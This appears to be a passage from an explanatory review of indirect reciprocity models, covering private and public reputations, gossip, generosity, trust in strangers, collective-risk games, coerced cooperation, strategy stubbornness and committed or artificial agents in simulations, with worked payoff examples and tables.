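Helping must raise the donor's payoff when the donor considers the recipient good, and must not raise it when the donor considers the recipient bad. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0, which gives the two earlier conditions for public assessment. If opinions are statistically independent, as when a single random observer sees each act, h_G equals h_B. The two conditions then have the same left side, which can't be both above and below c. Because the donor's opinion gives no information about what observers think, the donor does best by helping everyone or no one.

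The next table applies the conditions to b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% rate of wrong assessments. In the private case, everyone sees every act.

| Norm | Assessment | Gain from helping a recipient the donor considers good | Gain from helping a recipient the donor considers bad | Best way to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Public | 2.88 | −2.88 | Discriminate |
| Stern judging | Private | 0 | 0 | Refuse everyone |
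| Simple standing | Public | 2.88 | 0 | Discriminate |
| Simple standing | Private | 2.82 | 1.50 | Help everyone |

Stern judging ranks very differently in models with public and private assessment. When assessment is public, observers condemn anyone who helps a bad recipient, which makes discriminating especially attractive. When it is private, they condemn donors just as severely for disagreeing with them about the recipient. Half the observers disagree with the donor, so the rewards and penalties for discriminating cancel.

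Under simple standing, observers nearly always agree about good agents (h_G is 0.98) but agree much less often about bad ones (h_B is 0.52). About half of all bad opinions are mistakes about an agent whom nearly everyone else considers good. Refusing to help such an agent damages the donor's reputation, so when b = 3, donors do better if they ignore their bad opinions.

These results cover only newcomers who act differently but judge others by the same rule as everyone else, so a newcomer with a different assessment rule might still invade. The results also don't show whether a mixture of strategies can last. Murase and Hilbe point to earlier models in which simple standing and unconditional cooperators together keep out defectors, but nobody knows whether that mixture would survive a wider range of competitors.

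### Gossip and public institutions

If agents compare opinions, they can bring them closer together. In the model that Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, proposed, each agent first judges every other from one randomly chosen act. Agents then gossip in pairs, and each time one of them copies the other's opinion of some third agent. If h is the share of good opinions, then

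1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ),

where τ measures the amount of gossip. Murase and Hilbe's conditions then show how much gossip each norm requires, again with b = 3, c = 1 and 2% errors. The second column gives the average number of times that gossip overwrites each opinion in a group of 100.

| Gossip τ | Copies per opinion | Helping under stern judging | Stable? | Helping under simple standing | Stable? |
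|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | No | 88% | No |
| 0.2 | 10 | 60% | Yes | 93% | No |
| 1.1 | 54 | 95% | Yes | 97% | Yes |
| Unlimited | – | 98% | Yes | 98% | Yes |

Stern judging becomes stable with about a fifth of the gossip that simple standing needs, but at that level agents help only 60% of the time. Simple standing produces more help than stern judging at every finite level of gossip in the table. Where simple standing is unstable, the invaders are unconditional cooperators, and the harm comes later if they become common enough for defectors to exploit them.

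In this model, the number of copies per opinion needed to reach a given τ grows in proportion to group size, so a group of 1,000 would need about 100 copies per opinion just to stabilise stern judging. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit how large a group indirect reciprocity can sustain. The model lets any agent gossip with any other, whereas *Gossip Agents* (2026) treats reputation as opinions that spread over a changing network.

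A public institution can align opinions with less talk. Suppose it publishes one observer's opinion of each agent, and a share s of the population adopts these opinions. Two agents are then certain to agree if both follow the institution, which happens with probability s². In the formula, 1 − s² replaces e^(−τ). Stern judging is stable if more than 42% of agents follow the institution, and simple standing if more than 80% do. The institution needs funding and trust, and when it makes a mistake about someone, all its followers make the same mistake.

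### Judging from several acts

Observers can also agree more often without communicating if they base each opinion on more evidence. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* that most theory assumes scarce information, which makes consensus harder to reach. They study observers who judge from several acts, an approach the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Today sums up as "look twice, forgive once".

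A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. It assumes stern judging with a 2% error rate, and each observer independently chooses which of an agent's acts to judge it by.

- If observers judge from one act, agents help half the time.
- If observers look at two acts and condemn an agent for either, helping drops to about 32%.
- If they look at two acts and condemn an agent only when both seem bad, helping rises above 99.9%.

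Looking twice therefore helps only if observers are somewhat tolerant. A single misread act then no longer changes an opinion, so the chain of refusals in the five-agent example never starts. But observers also consider defectors good about 4% of the time, because misreading either of two refusals is enough.

Tolerance lets agents gain by occasionally refusing to help, as in Berger and Grüne's tolerant scoring. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent who randomly refuses one recipient in six earns about 2.07 per round, while everyone else earns 2.00.

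Finer-grained scores can also keep one mistake from changing an opinion. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each observer keeps a score from −5 to +5 for every agent. The observer adds 1 when the norm calls for a good assessment, subtracts 1 when it calls for a bad one, and treats the agent as good if the score is high enough. If Cora had given Ada a score of 5, misreading one act would have lowered it to 4, and Cora would still have helped Ada.

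With the same 5% rate of misreading and b = 5, L1, L2 and L7 each prevailed more than 80% of the time against unconditional cooperators and defectors, and L8 did so almost 70% of the time. L1, L2 and L7 kept the rate of helping at about 85% even when observers misread 10% of acts. L3 to L6 still failed. Their users did come to agree that their own kind was good, but once defectors had become common, cooperation had little chance of returning.

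Finer scores require observers to remember more, and an intermediate number of levels led to the most cooperation. A long scale also makes opinions slow to change, because an agent with the top score must refuse several times before it loses its good reputation. A modeller should therefore test agents who build up a high score and then start refusing.

### When generosity makes things worse

Generosity is the standard remedy for errors in direct reciprocity, where Tit For Tat does better if it sometimes forgives a defection. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested generosity in the leading eight norms. With assessment generosity, an observer sometimes assigns a good reputation where the norm calls for a bad one. With action generosity, a donor sometimes helps where the norm calls for a refusal.

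They used the same mixed group of 90 as before, with standing (L1) as the norm and generosity in 5% of cases.

| Case | Users of standing consider one another bad | They consider defectors good |
|---|---|---|
| No misreading, no generosity | 0% | 0% |
| No misreading, generous assessment | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 5% misreading, no generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 5% misreading, generous assessment | 12.5% | 13.9% |
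| 5% misreading, generous action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous assessment makes observers think worse of each other because they forgive independently. If Ada forgives Dev and Ben doesn't, she will consider Ben's refusal to help Dev unjustified. Her forgiveness has the same effect as misreading an act. Generous help, by contrast, is visible to everyone, and under the standing rule no observer thinks less of a donor for helping.

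Even so, generous action did little for cooperation once strategies competed, because defectors received some of the extra help. Only the staying strategy (L7) benefited. It did best when donors helped in about 8% of the cases where they would normally refuse, but even then it prevailed less than 30% of the time. L3 to L6 and L8 failed with every combination of the two kinds of generosity.

Both kinds of generosity raised the rate of helping when everyone used the same norm and no other strategy could enter. They did harm only in competition with defectors and unconditional cooperators, so a modeller who tests a norm only against itself learns little about whether generosity will help and can easily be misled.

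Generosity works better with image scoring, where observers ignore their opinion of the recipient when they judge the donor. Judging Dev leniently therefore can't lead an observer to judge Ben harshly. This is why generous scoring, which overlooks some refusals at random, can hold up under private assessment when more discerning norms fail.

### When to rely on one's own experience

Agents can avoid much of this trouble by judging partners only on how those partners have treated them, but they then learn nothing about a partner before the first meeting.

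Consider a group of n agents in which both partners choose whether to help at each meeting, and let δ be the probability that the same two will meet again. Agents read their own encounters correctly but misread those of others with probability ε, and they forgive some refusals. If they rely on their own experience, cooperation can be stable when

δ > c/b.

If they also use everything they see of third parties, the condition is

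δ > c/(b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2ε)b − c]).

With b = 3, c = 1 and 50 agents, agents who rely on their own experience need at least a one in three chance of meeting a partner again to sustain cooperation. Those who use third-party information need only a 1.2% chance if they misread 5% of what they see, and 8% if they misread 30%. The two requirements are equal when the misreading rate ε is (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third in this example. At 35%, third-party information can't sustain cooperation at all, however often partners meet. Giving third-party information partial weight never makes cooperation possible where both pure approaches fail.

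Cooperation has to get started as well as remain stable. In simulations where agents imitate successful strategies, third-party information leads to more cooperation when agents meet only a few times. When they meet very often, relying on their own experience works better, even if nobody misreads anything. This is because under image scoring each refusal harms the donor's reputation, so discriminators surrounded by defectors soon refuse one another too. Agents who rely on their own experience keep helping each other however many defectors they have refused, so they can spread more easily through a population that has stopped cooperating.

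## Setting how strangers are treated and how much cooperation is required

A donor will sometimes meet a recipient it knows nothing about, however well observers agree. A modeller has to decide how the donor treats such strangers, how good a record it requires from recipients it does know, and whether any rule obliges it to help. These settings are easy to confuse because each changes how often agents help, and people may call any of them "strict". If Ben refuses to help Eve, he may distrust strangers, or he may know that she has helped once but require her to have helped twice. If he helps her, he may be following a rule that obliges him to.

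### Trusting an unknown recipient

Nowak and Sigmund treated trust in strangers as a trait that can evolve. This trust is the probability p that a discriminator helps a recipient it knows nothing about. They used the version of their model in which each agent is both a donor and a recipient in every round. Nobody has a record in the first round, and everyone sees every act after that.

Helping a stranger in the first round lowers the donor's payoff by c and gives it a good score for the second. If a share d of the population discriminates, that score is worth an extra bd on average. The effect ends there, because the donor's second act replaces its score and depends only on whom it meets. More trusting discriminators therefore do better than less trusting ones if

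bd > c, or d > c/b.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and that Ada trusts every stranger while Ben trusts half of them. If 60% of agents discriminate, Ada gains 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per stranger and Ben averages 0.4. If only 30% discriminate, trusting a stranger loses 0.1 and Ben does better, but with so few discriminators, defectors would take over anyway. Wherever cooperation can last, selection favours discriminators who trust strangers more often, until p reaches 1. Nowak and Sigmund therefore set p to 1 for the rest of their analysis.

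Distrust also lets defectors persist. Unconditional cooperators never refuse a stranger, so they do better than wary discriminators when discriminators are common. Their share then grows until defectors can return. In the two-round game with the same payoffs, the three strategies balance when two thirds of agents discriminate and the rest are unconditional cooperators and defectors in the ratio p to 1 − p. If p = 0.5, a sixth of the population defects at this balance and agents help half the time. If p = 0.9, 3% defect and agents help 90% of the time. The population cycles around this balance without settling, and random shocks can widen the cycles until defectors take over.

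Under image scoring, the argument for trusting strangers also applies to helping known defectors, which is the scoring dilemma described earlier. Assessment rules that don't penalise donors for refusing to help bad recipients avoid this dilemma and can still reward donors for trusting strangers. Full cooperation requires that trust, because donors who can't read every record would otherwise refuse to help some cooperative recipients.

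Some models don't allow for distrust of strangers. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, a learning agent observes "good" when it can't see its partner's reputation, so it can't learn to treat a stranger differently from a partner with a good record. To study distrust in such a model, a modeller has to add "unknown" as a separate observation.

### What trust gives to defectors

If everyone sees every act, a defector benefits from trust only in the first round, when discriminators give it an average of bpd. If donors know a recipient's record only with probability q, a defector benefits throughout its life, because in every round some donors don't know its record and treat it as a stranger.

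The table uses Nowak and Sigmund's payoffs for this second case, in which agents have one role per round. The parameters are b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, with full trust in strangers and nearly everyone discriminating.

| Visibility q | Defector's income from donors who don't know its record | Income from donors who know it but see no refusal yet | Total | Discriminator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
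| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 10 |

At q = 0.4, a defector gets nearly as much from trust alone as a discriminator earns in total. If discriminators stopped trusting strangers, everyone else would lose the same help as defectors, because a donor who doesn't know a recipient's record can't single out defectors. A good record adds qb whatever p is, so its advantage can be increased by better visibility but not by distrust.

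### How good a record to demand

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, an agent's score rises by 1 each time it helps and falls by 1 each time it refuses. A donor helps recipients whose score is at least k. Here a lenient donor with k = −1 and a strict donor with k = 1 consider the same five recipients.

| Recipient | Record | Score | Lenient donor | Strict donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | Helped twice | 2 | Helps | Helps |
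| Eve | Newcomer | 0 | Helps | Refuses |
| Cora | Helped once, then tried to help and failed | 0 | Helps | Refuses |
| Ben | Refused Dev in his only turn as donor | −1 | Helps | Refuses |
| Dev | Refused three times | −3 | Refuses | Refuses |

Both donors identify Dev. The strict donor also refuses Eve, Cora and Ben, none of whom is a defector.

Suppose one agent joins an established group in which everyone else has a high score. As before, it has on average one turn as recipient before each turn as donor. With b = 3, it loses 3 each time it is a recipient and gets no help.

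| Threshold k | Help that a newcomer misses | Help it misses if its first attempt to help fails | Help that a defector receives before exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Under the strict threshold, one accident triples a newcomer's loss because the newcomer must then help twice to reach a score of 1. Under the lenient threshold, the newcomer loses nothing, but each defector receives two benefits without helping.

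These figures assume that established members are there to receive the newcomer's help and later return it. In Nowak and Sigmund's program, every agent starts each generation with a score of 0. If all of them use k = 1, nobody qualifies for help, so nobody can earn a better score by helping, and these strict discriminators behave exactly like defectors. This is why Nowak and Sigmund count only strategies with k of 0 or less as cooperative. How strict a threshold is depends on the gap between it and the starting score, so anyone who reports a threshold should report the starting score too.

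Even k = 0 can fail if many agents start with bad scores. Nowak and Sigmund found numerically that a population in which everyone uses k = 0 and scores are unbounded can still reach full cooperation if at most about 73.8% of agents start below 0. This limit depends on the exact starting scores. It is one half if the bad agents all start at −1 and the others at 0, because the update rule is symmetric about the threshold. With k = −1, everyone in that population would qualify for help from the start.

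In the runs where agents see only some encounters, Nowak and Sigmund gave unknown agents a score of 0, so the threshold k also determines how donors treat strangers. When k rises from 0 to 1, donors require a better record and also stop trusting strangers. To find out which change matters, a modeller needs a separate parameter, p, for unknown recipients.

### Tasks that need enough contributors

Researchers use the collective-risk game to study tasks that benefit nobody unless enough members of a group contribute. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which each player received €40 and groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120 for a climate advertisement. Each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost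 that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

A player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. One who gives nothing in a failing group keeps an average of €4 at 90% risk, but €36 at 10% risk. Players are therefore better off in a successful group only when the risk is high. Even at 90% risk, only about half the groups succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that high risk raised contributions, but most groups narrowly missed the target, wasting nearly everything they gave.

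In a simpler version, each of N members either contributes or doesn't, and the group succeeds if at least M contribute. Suppose every member gains 10 if the group succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, and each contributor gives up 2. If exactly M − 1 others contribute, an agent's contribution raises its payoff from −2 to 8. In every other case, contributing lowers its payoff by 2. The best choice therefore depends on how many others will contribute, unlike in the donation game, where refusing always saves c.

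### Avoiding defectors only after a failure

Agents in such a game could refuse to join groups that contain known defectors. Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2020) studied this with people, robots and an evolutionary model in *Picky losers and carefree winners prevail in collective risk dilemmas*.

In the first experiment, 70 people each formed a band with two robots. In each of five rounds, players invested either in their instrument, which made the band's album more likely to succeed, or in marketing, which raised their own profit if the album succeeded. One robot always chose the instrument and the other always chose marketing. The researchers scripted the dice so that half the participants won and half lost, then asked participants which robot they would choose for a future game. Among the losers, 34 chose the cooperative robot and 1 chose the defector. Among the winners, the split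 was 21 to 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evolutionary model tests whether such behaviour could spread. Besides unconditional cooperators and defectors, it includes strict cooperators, who always refuse to play with defectors, and outcome-based cooperators, who refuse only if their last group failed. If anyone refuses, the group doesn't play and everyone gets 0.

If a group of eight needs six contributors, it succeeds with two defectors and each contributor gets 8, but with three it fails and each contributor gets −4. A strict cooperator stays out of both groups, so it avoids the loss but also misses the gain. Joining a group with defectors is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one third, or above 58% if contributing costs 5 instead of 2. An agent can roughly estimate that chance from its last result, because groups succeed more often when defectors are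 rare.

Consistent with this, Santos and colleagues found that strict cooperators did best when competing only against defectors. When outcome-based cooperators were added, they were the most common type in groups of eight that needed four or six contributors. Their advantage over strict cooperators was greatest when contributors gave up little. In groups of seven that needed all seven to contribute, strict cooperators did slightly better, because a single defector made the group fail.

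Santos and colleagues then simulated eight strategies in which agents identified each defector only with probability q. When groups of seven needed six contributors, cooperation disappeared at q near 0 but could become common once q exceeded about 0.1. Such weak detection is enough partly because a single refusal stops the group. If four wary members each have a 10% chance of spotting each of three defectors, the group goes ahead with probability 0.9¹², or 28%. The threshold would probably be higher where a single member can't veto the project.

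In an online follow-up, participants played the band game with two artificial agents and rated from 1 to 7 how much they would like to join various teams.

| Defectors among the two teammates | Average rating after winning | Average rating after losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Winners tolerated one defector much better than losers did, but not two. By the end of this game, a band needs about two cooperators out of three to succeed, so winners were lenient only towards bands that could still succeed. The evidence is modest, since only 41 of the 90 participants passed the attention checks and all the choices were hypothetical.

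### When one bad member should stop the group

When reputations matter, observers must also decide how to judge someone who refuses to contribute to a group of good and bad members. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three in which each player can put 1 into a pool. The pool is multiplied by R and shared equally among all three. Observers judge a player by the player's reputation, the reputations of both co-players and whether the player contributed, which gives 12 cases.

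With all error rates at 2%, 656 cooperative norms were stable at R = 2. Only 128 remained stable at R = 1.1, where cooperation creates little surplus. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both co-players are good. If exactly one co-player is bad, good players withhold their contribution and keep their good reputation.

Good players need to withhold cooperation even when only one of their two co-players is bad. A rare defector in a good population nearly always meets two good players, each of whom sees one bad co-player and one good one. If these players waited for two bad co-players, they would hardly ever refuse the defector. Because groups with two bad co-players seldom occur, the 128 norms can differ freely in how they treat such groups.

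The strict cooperators in the collective-risk game also stop at one defector, yet they often did worse than more tolerant agents because refusal has a different effect there. In the model of Wei and colleagues, refusal lowers the income of players with a bad reputation and so deters defection. In the collective-risk model, it mainly keeps the group out of a project that might fail, which is unnecessary if the group has contributors to spare. "One bad, halt" therefore needs testing before it is applied to a task with a low M.

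Twelve of the 128 norms also have a trap that two-player models lack. Under these norms, bad players can regain a good reputation only in certain groups, or not at all. If too few agents are good at the start, the population moves towards a state in which nearly everyone is bad. Group size makes this worse, because if 10% of agents are good, a player meets two good co-players only 1% of the time. The trap appeared when observers wrongly assigned bad reputations far more often than good ones (5% against 0.01%), but not when the two rates were similar.

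### Obliging agents to cooperate

A society can also demand cooperation and punish those who fall short. Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Being Unearnest*, modelled this with four types of agent. Strong reciprocators cooperate and punish cheats. Trusters cooperate but never punish. Exploitive egoists cheat and punish anyone who doesn't cooperate with them. Opportunists cheat when they can and otherwise cooperate just enough to avoid punishment.

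The standard of cooperation is the share of full cooperation that an opportunist must offer to escape punishment. Suppose that mutual cooperation brings each agent 2 and that cheating transfers 3 from the victim to the cheat. These are the payoffs from meeting an opportunist, leaving out the model's smaller terms.

| Agent | Standard of 20% | Standard of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong reciprocator | +0.4 | +1.2 |
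| Exploitive egoist | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Truster | −3 | −3 |

A higher standard of cooperation benefits only agents who punish. Trusters gain nothing, because opportunists have no reason to fear them. Opportunists gain more from strong reciprocators but lose more to egoists, so their numbers hardly change.

In the simulations, up to 5,000 agents moved about, met, and gained or lost resources. They reproduced when they had enough and died when they had none. Hernandez and colleagues measured voluntary cooperation across 3,000 runs with varying payoffs by counting encounters between two willing cooperators. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome changes when a setting rises by one standard deviation.

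| Setting | Voluntary cooperation | Coerced cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher standard | −0.15 | +0.26 | −0.05 |
| Harsher punishment | −0.25 | +0.31 | −0.14 |

Both settings made opportunists comply more but reduced cooperation overall, though a higher standard barely reduced it. The higher standard mainly replaced trusters with exploitive egoists. Harsher punishment made feuds more damaging, so strong reciprocators declined and opportunists replaced them.

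An experiment with 418 people supports the result for punishment. Over 50 rounds, participants chose among the four strategies while facing computer players they believed were human. As punishment went from low to high, strong reciprocity fell from 30% to 18% of choices, and opportunism rose from 48% to 58%. If participants had met each other at random, the chance that both were willing cooperators would have fallen from about 19% to 10%. The experiment didn't vary the standard of cooperation, so the evidence on stricter standards comes only from simulation.

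These agents have no reputations, but compulsion can also weaken voluntary help in a reputation model. In the earlier image-scoring example, with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and q = 0.8, an act of help returns about 1.96 to the donor when nearly everyone discriminates. If a rule forces donors to help in a random half of their turns, whoever the recipient is, agents with a bad score receive help in half the cases where discriminators would have refused them. This halves the value of a good score, so an act of help returns only 0.98, less than its cost of 1. Defectors can then spread, and helping may fall from nearly 100% to the 50% that the rule enforces.

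If a rule requiring donors to help exempts those who know that the recipient has a bad score, a good score keeps its full value. The details of such a rule can therefore matter more than its strength, and a simulation with a "cooperation demand" parameter should count forced and voluntary help separately.

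## Setting how stubbornly agents keep their strategies

The agents in Hernandez and colleagues' simulation kept their type for life, so the mix of types changed only as some agents reproduced and others died. In many other models, agents can copy someone who earns more or try another strategy at random. A modeller has to choose among these processes and set how readily agents change, because their stubbornness can affect which strategy wins.

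### How agents change strategy

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring replace the whole population. To make this population more stubborn, a modeller can replace only a share s of it each generation. A strategy with share x and payoff P then has the share

x′ = (1 − s)x + s × xP/P̄

in the next generation, where P̄ is the average payoff. If 30% of agents discriminate and earn 20% more than average, their share rises to 36% under full replacement but only to 30.6% if s = 0.1.

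Under imitation, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × lead)),

where the lead is how much more the other agent earns. The number β, called the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. If β = 1 and the lead is 0.5, the poorer agent copies the richer one 62% of the time, and the richer copies the poorer 38% of the time. At β = 10 these figures are 99% and 1%.

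β affects the direction in which agents switch strategies but not how often they switch, because the two switching probabilities always add up to 1. A low β is therefore not the same as stubbornness, though the two are easy to confuse. A modeller can make agents stubborn by multiplying both probabilities by a number below 1.

Most programs also include random exploration, in which an agent occasionally adopts a strategy regardless of payoffs. Stubborn agents rarely explore, and in the extreme case some never copy or explore.

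### When one strategy is more stubborn than another

If every agent revises its strategy half as often, each change takes twice as long, but the population still spends the same share of its time in each state. This is exact if reputations settle before anyone changes strategy, as many models assume. So if making all agents equally stubborn changes long-run cooperation, either reputations did not have time to settle or the run was too short.

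Unequal stubbornness is different. Suppose that a share d of agents discriminate and the rest defect, under stern judging with full visibility and no errors. Discriminators are always good, while a defector becomes good whenever it refuses a bad recipient. If every agent takes both roles in each round, discriminators lead defectors by

(bd − c)/(2 − d).

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators normally spread once they exceed one third of the population. If defectors alone revise their strategies half as often, discriminators need a large enough payoff lead to make copying them twice as likely as copying a defector.

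| Who revises half as often | Share above which discriminators spread, β = 1 | The same, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or everybody | 33% | 33% |
| Only defectors | 65% | 37% |
| Only discriminators | any share | 29% |

With weak selection, stubborn discriminators can spread when rare, even though they earn less than defectors, because they convert others more often than others convert them. A modeller who gives strategies different revision rates should therefore check whether the winning strategy succeeded because of its payoff or only because of its stubbornness.

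### A minority that cannot help

In 1999 the biologists Arnon Lotem, Michael Fishman and Lewi Stone pointed out that some individuals cannot help anyone, for instance because they are young or ill. A permanent minority of such individuals can stabilise discriminators and so keep others helping.

The minority of agents who can never help stops the drift of the 1998 models because discriminators have someone to refuse even when there are no defectors. Unconditional cooperators keep giving up c to help this minority, while discriminators save it.

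The table shows total payoffs over a life of exactly four rounds, with b = 3, c = 1 and full visibility. Everyone takes both roles in each round. Half the population discriminates. In the first case, the other half always helps. In the other two cases, 40% of the population always helps and 10% is unable to help.

| Strategy of an agent able to help | Everyone can help | 10% cannot, image scoring | 10% cannot, standing |
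|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 8.00 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Discriminate | 8.00 | 6.85 | 7.10 |
| Never help | 7.50 | 6.30 | 6.30 |

Under the standing rule, a discriminator saves 0.1 in each of the last three rounds and keeps its good reputation. This advantage over unconditional cooperators doesn't depend on how many others discriminate, so selection instead of drift drives the balance between the two strategies.

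Under image scoring, refusing to help also damages the discriminator's own score, so discriminators have only a small advantage, which depends on the mixture of strategies. If 70% of agents discriminate, unconditional cooperators earn slightly more. Selection therefore pushes the population towards 58% discriminators, safely above the 44% at which defectors would do as well as unconditional cooperators. The size of the minority changes the strength of selection but not the final mixture, as long as the population can still reach 58% discriminators.

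Longer lives reduce this protection. Over ten rounds, the mixture settles at 37.8% discriminators, and defectors do as well as unconditional cooperators when discriminators make up 37.0%. The two shares are equal when there is a constant chance of another round, and also when intended help sometimes fails. Image scoring therefore needs more than a minority of agents who are unable to help to keep defectors out.

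Roberts tested the idea with 10,000 agents on 100 islands, with b = 2 and c = 1. In each generation, a random 10% couldn't help others, whatever their strategy. Under image scoring with random partners, this minority damped the usual cycles and raised cooperation from an average of 52% to a moderately high level.

When agents could choose their partners, however, the same minority lowered cooperation from 96% to 81%. Partner choice already kept defectors out, so the minority mainly reduced the number of agents able to help. With a tenth of agents unable to help, the highest possible level of cooperation was about 90%, which is close to the 81% observed.

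In Roberts's model, agents unable to help still carry and pass on ordinary strategies. Permanent defectors who choose not to help may have a different effect. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) combines 20% permanent defectors with 80% discriminators under stern judging. The discriminators can change how often they rely on stereotypes but can't become defectors. Cooperation is lower with the defectors than without them. This model can't show the stabilising effect, which comes from slowing the spread of unconditional cooperators, because it doesn't include any.

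### Committed cooperators

Researchers also call committed agents, like those in Heller and Mohlin's model, zealots. In a donation game without reputations, committed unconditional cooperators never make helping the better choice for others. If 30% of agents always help and b = 3, a defector receives 0.9 from them per round. An agent who starts helping receives the same 0.9 but gives up 1. Adding more committed cooperators raises both payoffs equally, so defectors earn more but still have no reason to help.

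Stubborn agents can tip a population when a task needs a minimum number of contributors. In the earlier example, where a group of eight needs six, an agent does better by contributing if the chance that exactly five of the other seven contribute is above one sixth. In randomly formed groups, this holds when between about 50% and 88% of the population contributes.

If committed agents make up just over half the population, others gain by joining them. If they make up more than 88%, the group will probably succeed anyway, so the remaining agents do better by keeping their money. The number of committed cooperators needed depends on the game, and adding more does not always help.

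### Committed discriminators with public reputations

Discriminators can be more effective as committed agents, because they make a good reputation worth having. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, placed artificial agents with fixed strategies among adaptive agents that copy one another and explore in 1% of updates. The adaptive agents represent people, but the study had no human participants. The population has 100 members in total, assessment is public, and each type of error occurs 1% of the time.

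At b/c = 2, cooperation was low without artificial agents. About 5% committed discriminators were enough for almost universal cooperation under simple standing and stern judging. At b/c = 1.1, about 15% were needed. (The paper prints 0.05% and 0.15%, but these must be fractions rather than percentages, since 0.05% of 100 agents is less than one agent.) Under image scoring, cooperation rose at first and then declined slightly as more discriminators were added. Under shunning, the discriminators had little effect.

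The figure of 5% is surprising because helping is advantageous at b/c = 2 only if at least half the population discriminates. Part of the explanation is that adaptive agents can copy committed ones, but committed agents never copy anyone.

In a population of 90 defectors and 10 discriminators under stern judging, with b = 2, c = 1, β = 1 and no errors or exploration, defectors earn 0.42 more than discriminators. When agents from the two groups compare payoffs, a defector copies a discriminator 40% of the time and a discriminator copies a defector 60% of the time, so discriminators lose three members for every two they gain. If five discriminators are committed, only the other five can switch, but defectors can still copy all ten. Discriminators then gain about four members for every three they lose.

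This advantage shrinks as adaptive discriminators become more common. When there are between 17 and 38 discriminators, they again lose up to 6% more members than they gain. In a population of 100, chance can easily move their number past this range.

Copying explains only part of the effect. When Pires and Santos prevented adaptive agents from copying artificial ones, the effect weakened but followed the same pattern. Committed discriminators also change payoffs directly by helping good agents and refusing bad ones.

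Pires and Santos also gave the artificial discriminators a permanent reputation. Discriminators with a good reputation brought high cooperation even under shunning. When their reputation was bad, a small number of them still increased cooperation under the other three norms, but larger numbers reduced it, partly because they refused to help one another.

The other two strategies worked badly. Defectors exploited the committed unconditional cooperators, and cooperation among adaptive agents hardly changed. Modellers should report the adaptive agents' rate of helping separately, because the overall rate can obscure this failure. If 20% of agents always help and the rest help 10% of the time, the overall rate is 28%, although the adaptive agents are no more cooperative than before.

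A small share of committed defectors destroyed cooperation under every norm, even when b was high. Roberts found a stabilising effect, but the agents unable to help in that model passed on whatever strategy they carried, while adaptive agents in this one can copy defection itself from the committed defectors. Anyone adding permanent defectors should run the model both with and without letting other agents copy them.

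### One artificial agent among private opinions

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether an artificial agent could limit the damage that disagreement causes under private assessment. Each of 100 adaptive agents meets the artificial agent in a share τ of its encounters and another adaptive agent in the rest. The adaptive agents cannot copy the artificial agent, and in the main analysis they judge it only by whether it helps, because experiments suggest that people judge machines mainly by their actions and humans more by their intentions.

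Without the artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, and stayed below 65% under image scoring. With an artificial discriminator, cooperation could become almost universal under all four norms. Fairly infrequent contact with it was enough to raise cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, while under stern judging and shunning, cooperation jumped once contact became frequent.

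A payoff comparison helps to explain the jump. Suppose that no adaptive agent discriminates, so only the artificial agent treats helpers and defectors differently. If it considers helpers good with probability r_C and defectors good with probability r_D, helping pays when

τb(r_C − r_D) > c.

Under image scoring without errors, the artificial agent judges everyone correctly. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping then raises an agent's payoff only if the share of encounters involving the artificial agent, τ, exceeds one third. Useful opinions are harder to form under stern judging. In a population of defectors, half the recipients the artificial agent observes may look good and half bad, so it often condemns a helper for helping someone it considers bad. Its direct encounters are more informative because it considers itself good. Pires and Santos's equations then give a difference between r_C and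 r_D of τ/(2 − τ), which raises the threshold for τ to two thirds.

These thresholds don't account for errors, chance or discrimination by adaptive agents, all of which can shift the point where cooperation starts to spread. Under simple standing, for example, adaptive discriminators can help the artificial agent exclude defectors.

Once cooperation was established, most adaptive agents helped unconditionally, and the artificial agent did most of the discriminating. The population would therefore have little protection against defectors if the artificial agent were removed. A modeller can test this by removing that agent after cooperation is established.

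Making the artificial agent an unconditional cooperator reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and usually resulted in no cooperation under the other norms. An artificial defector reduced cooperation in most cases.

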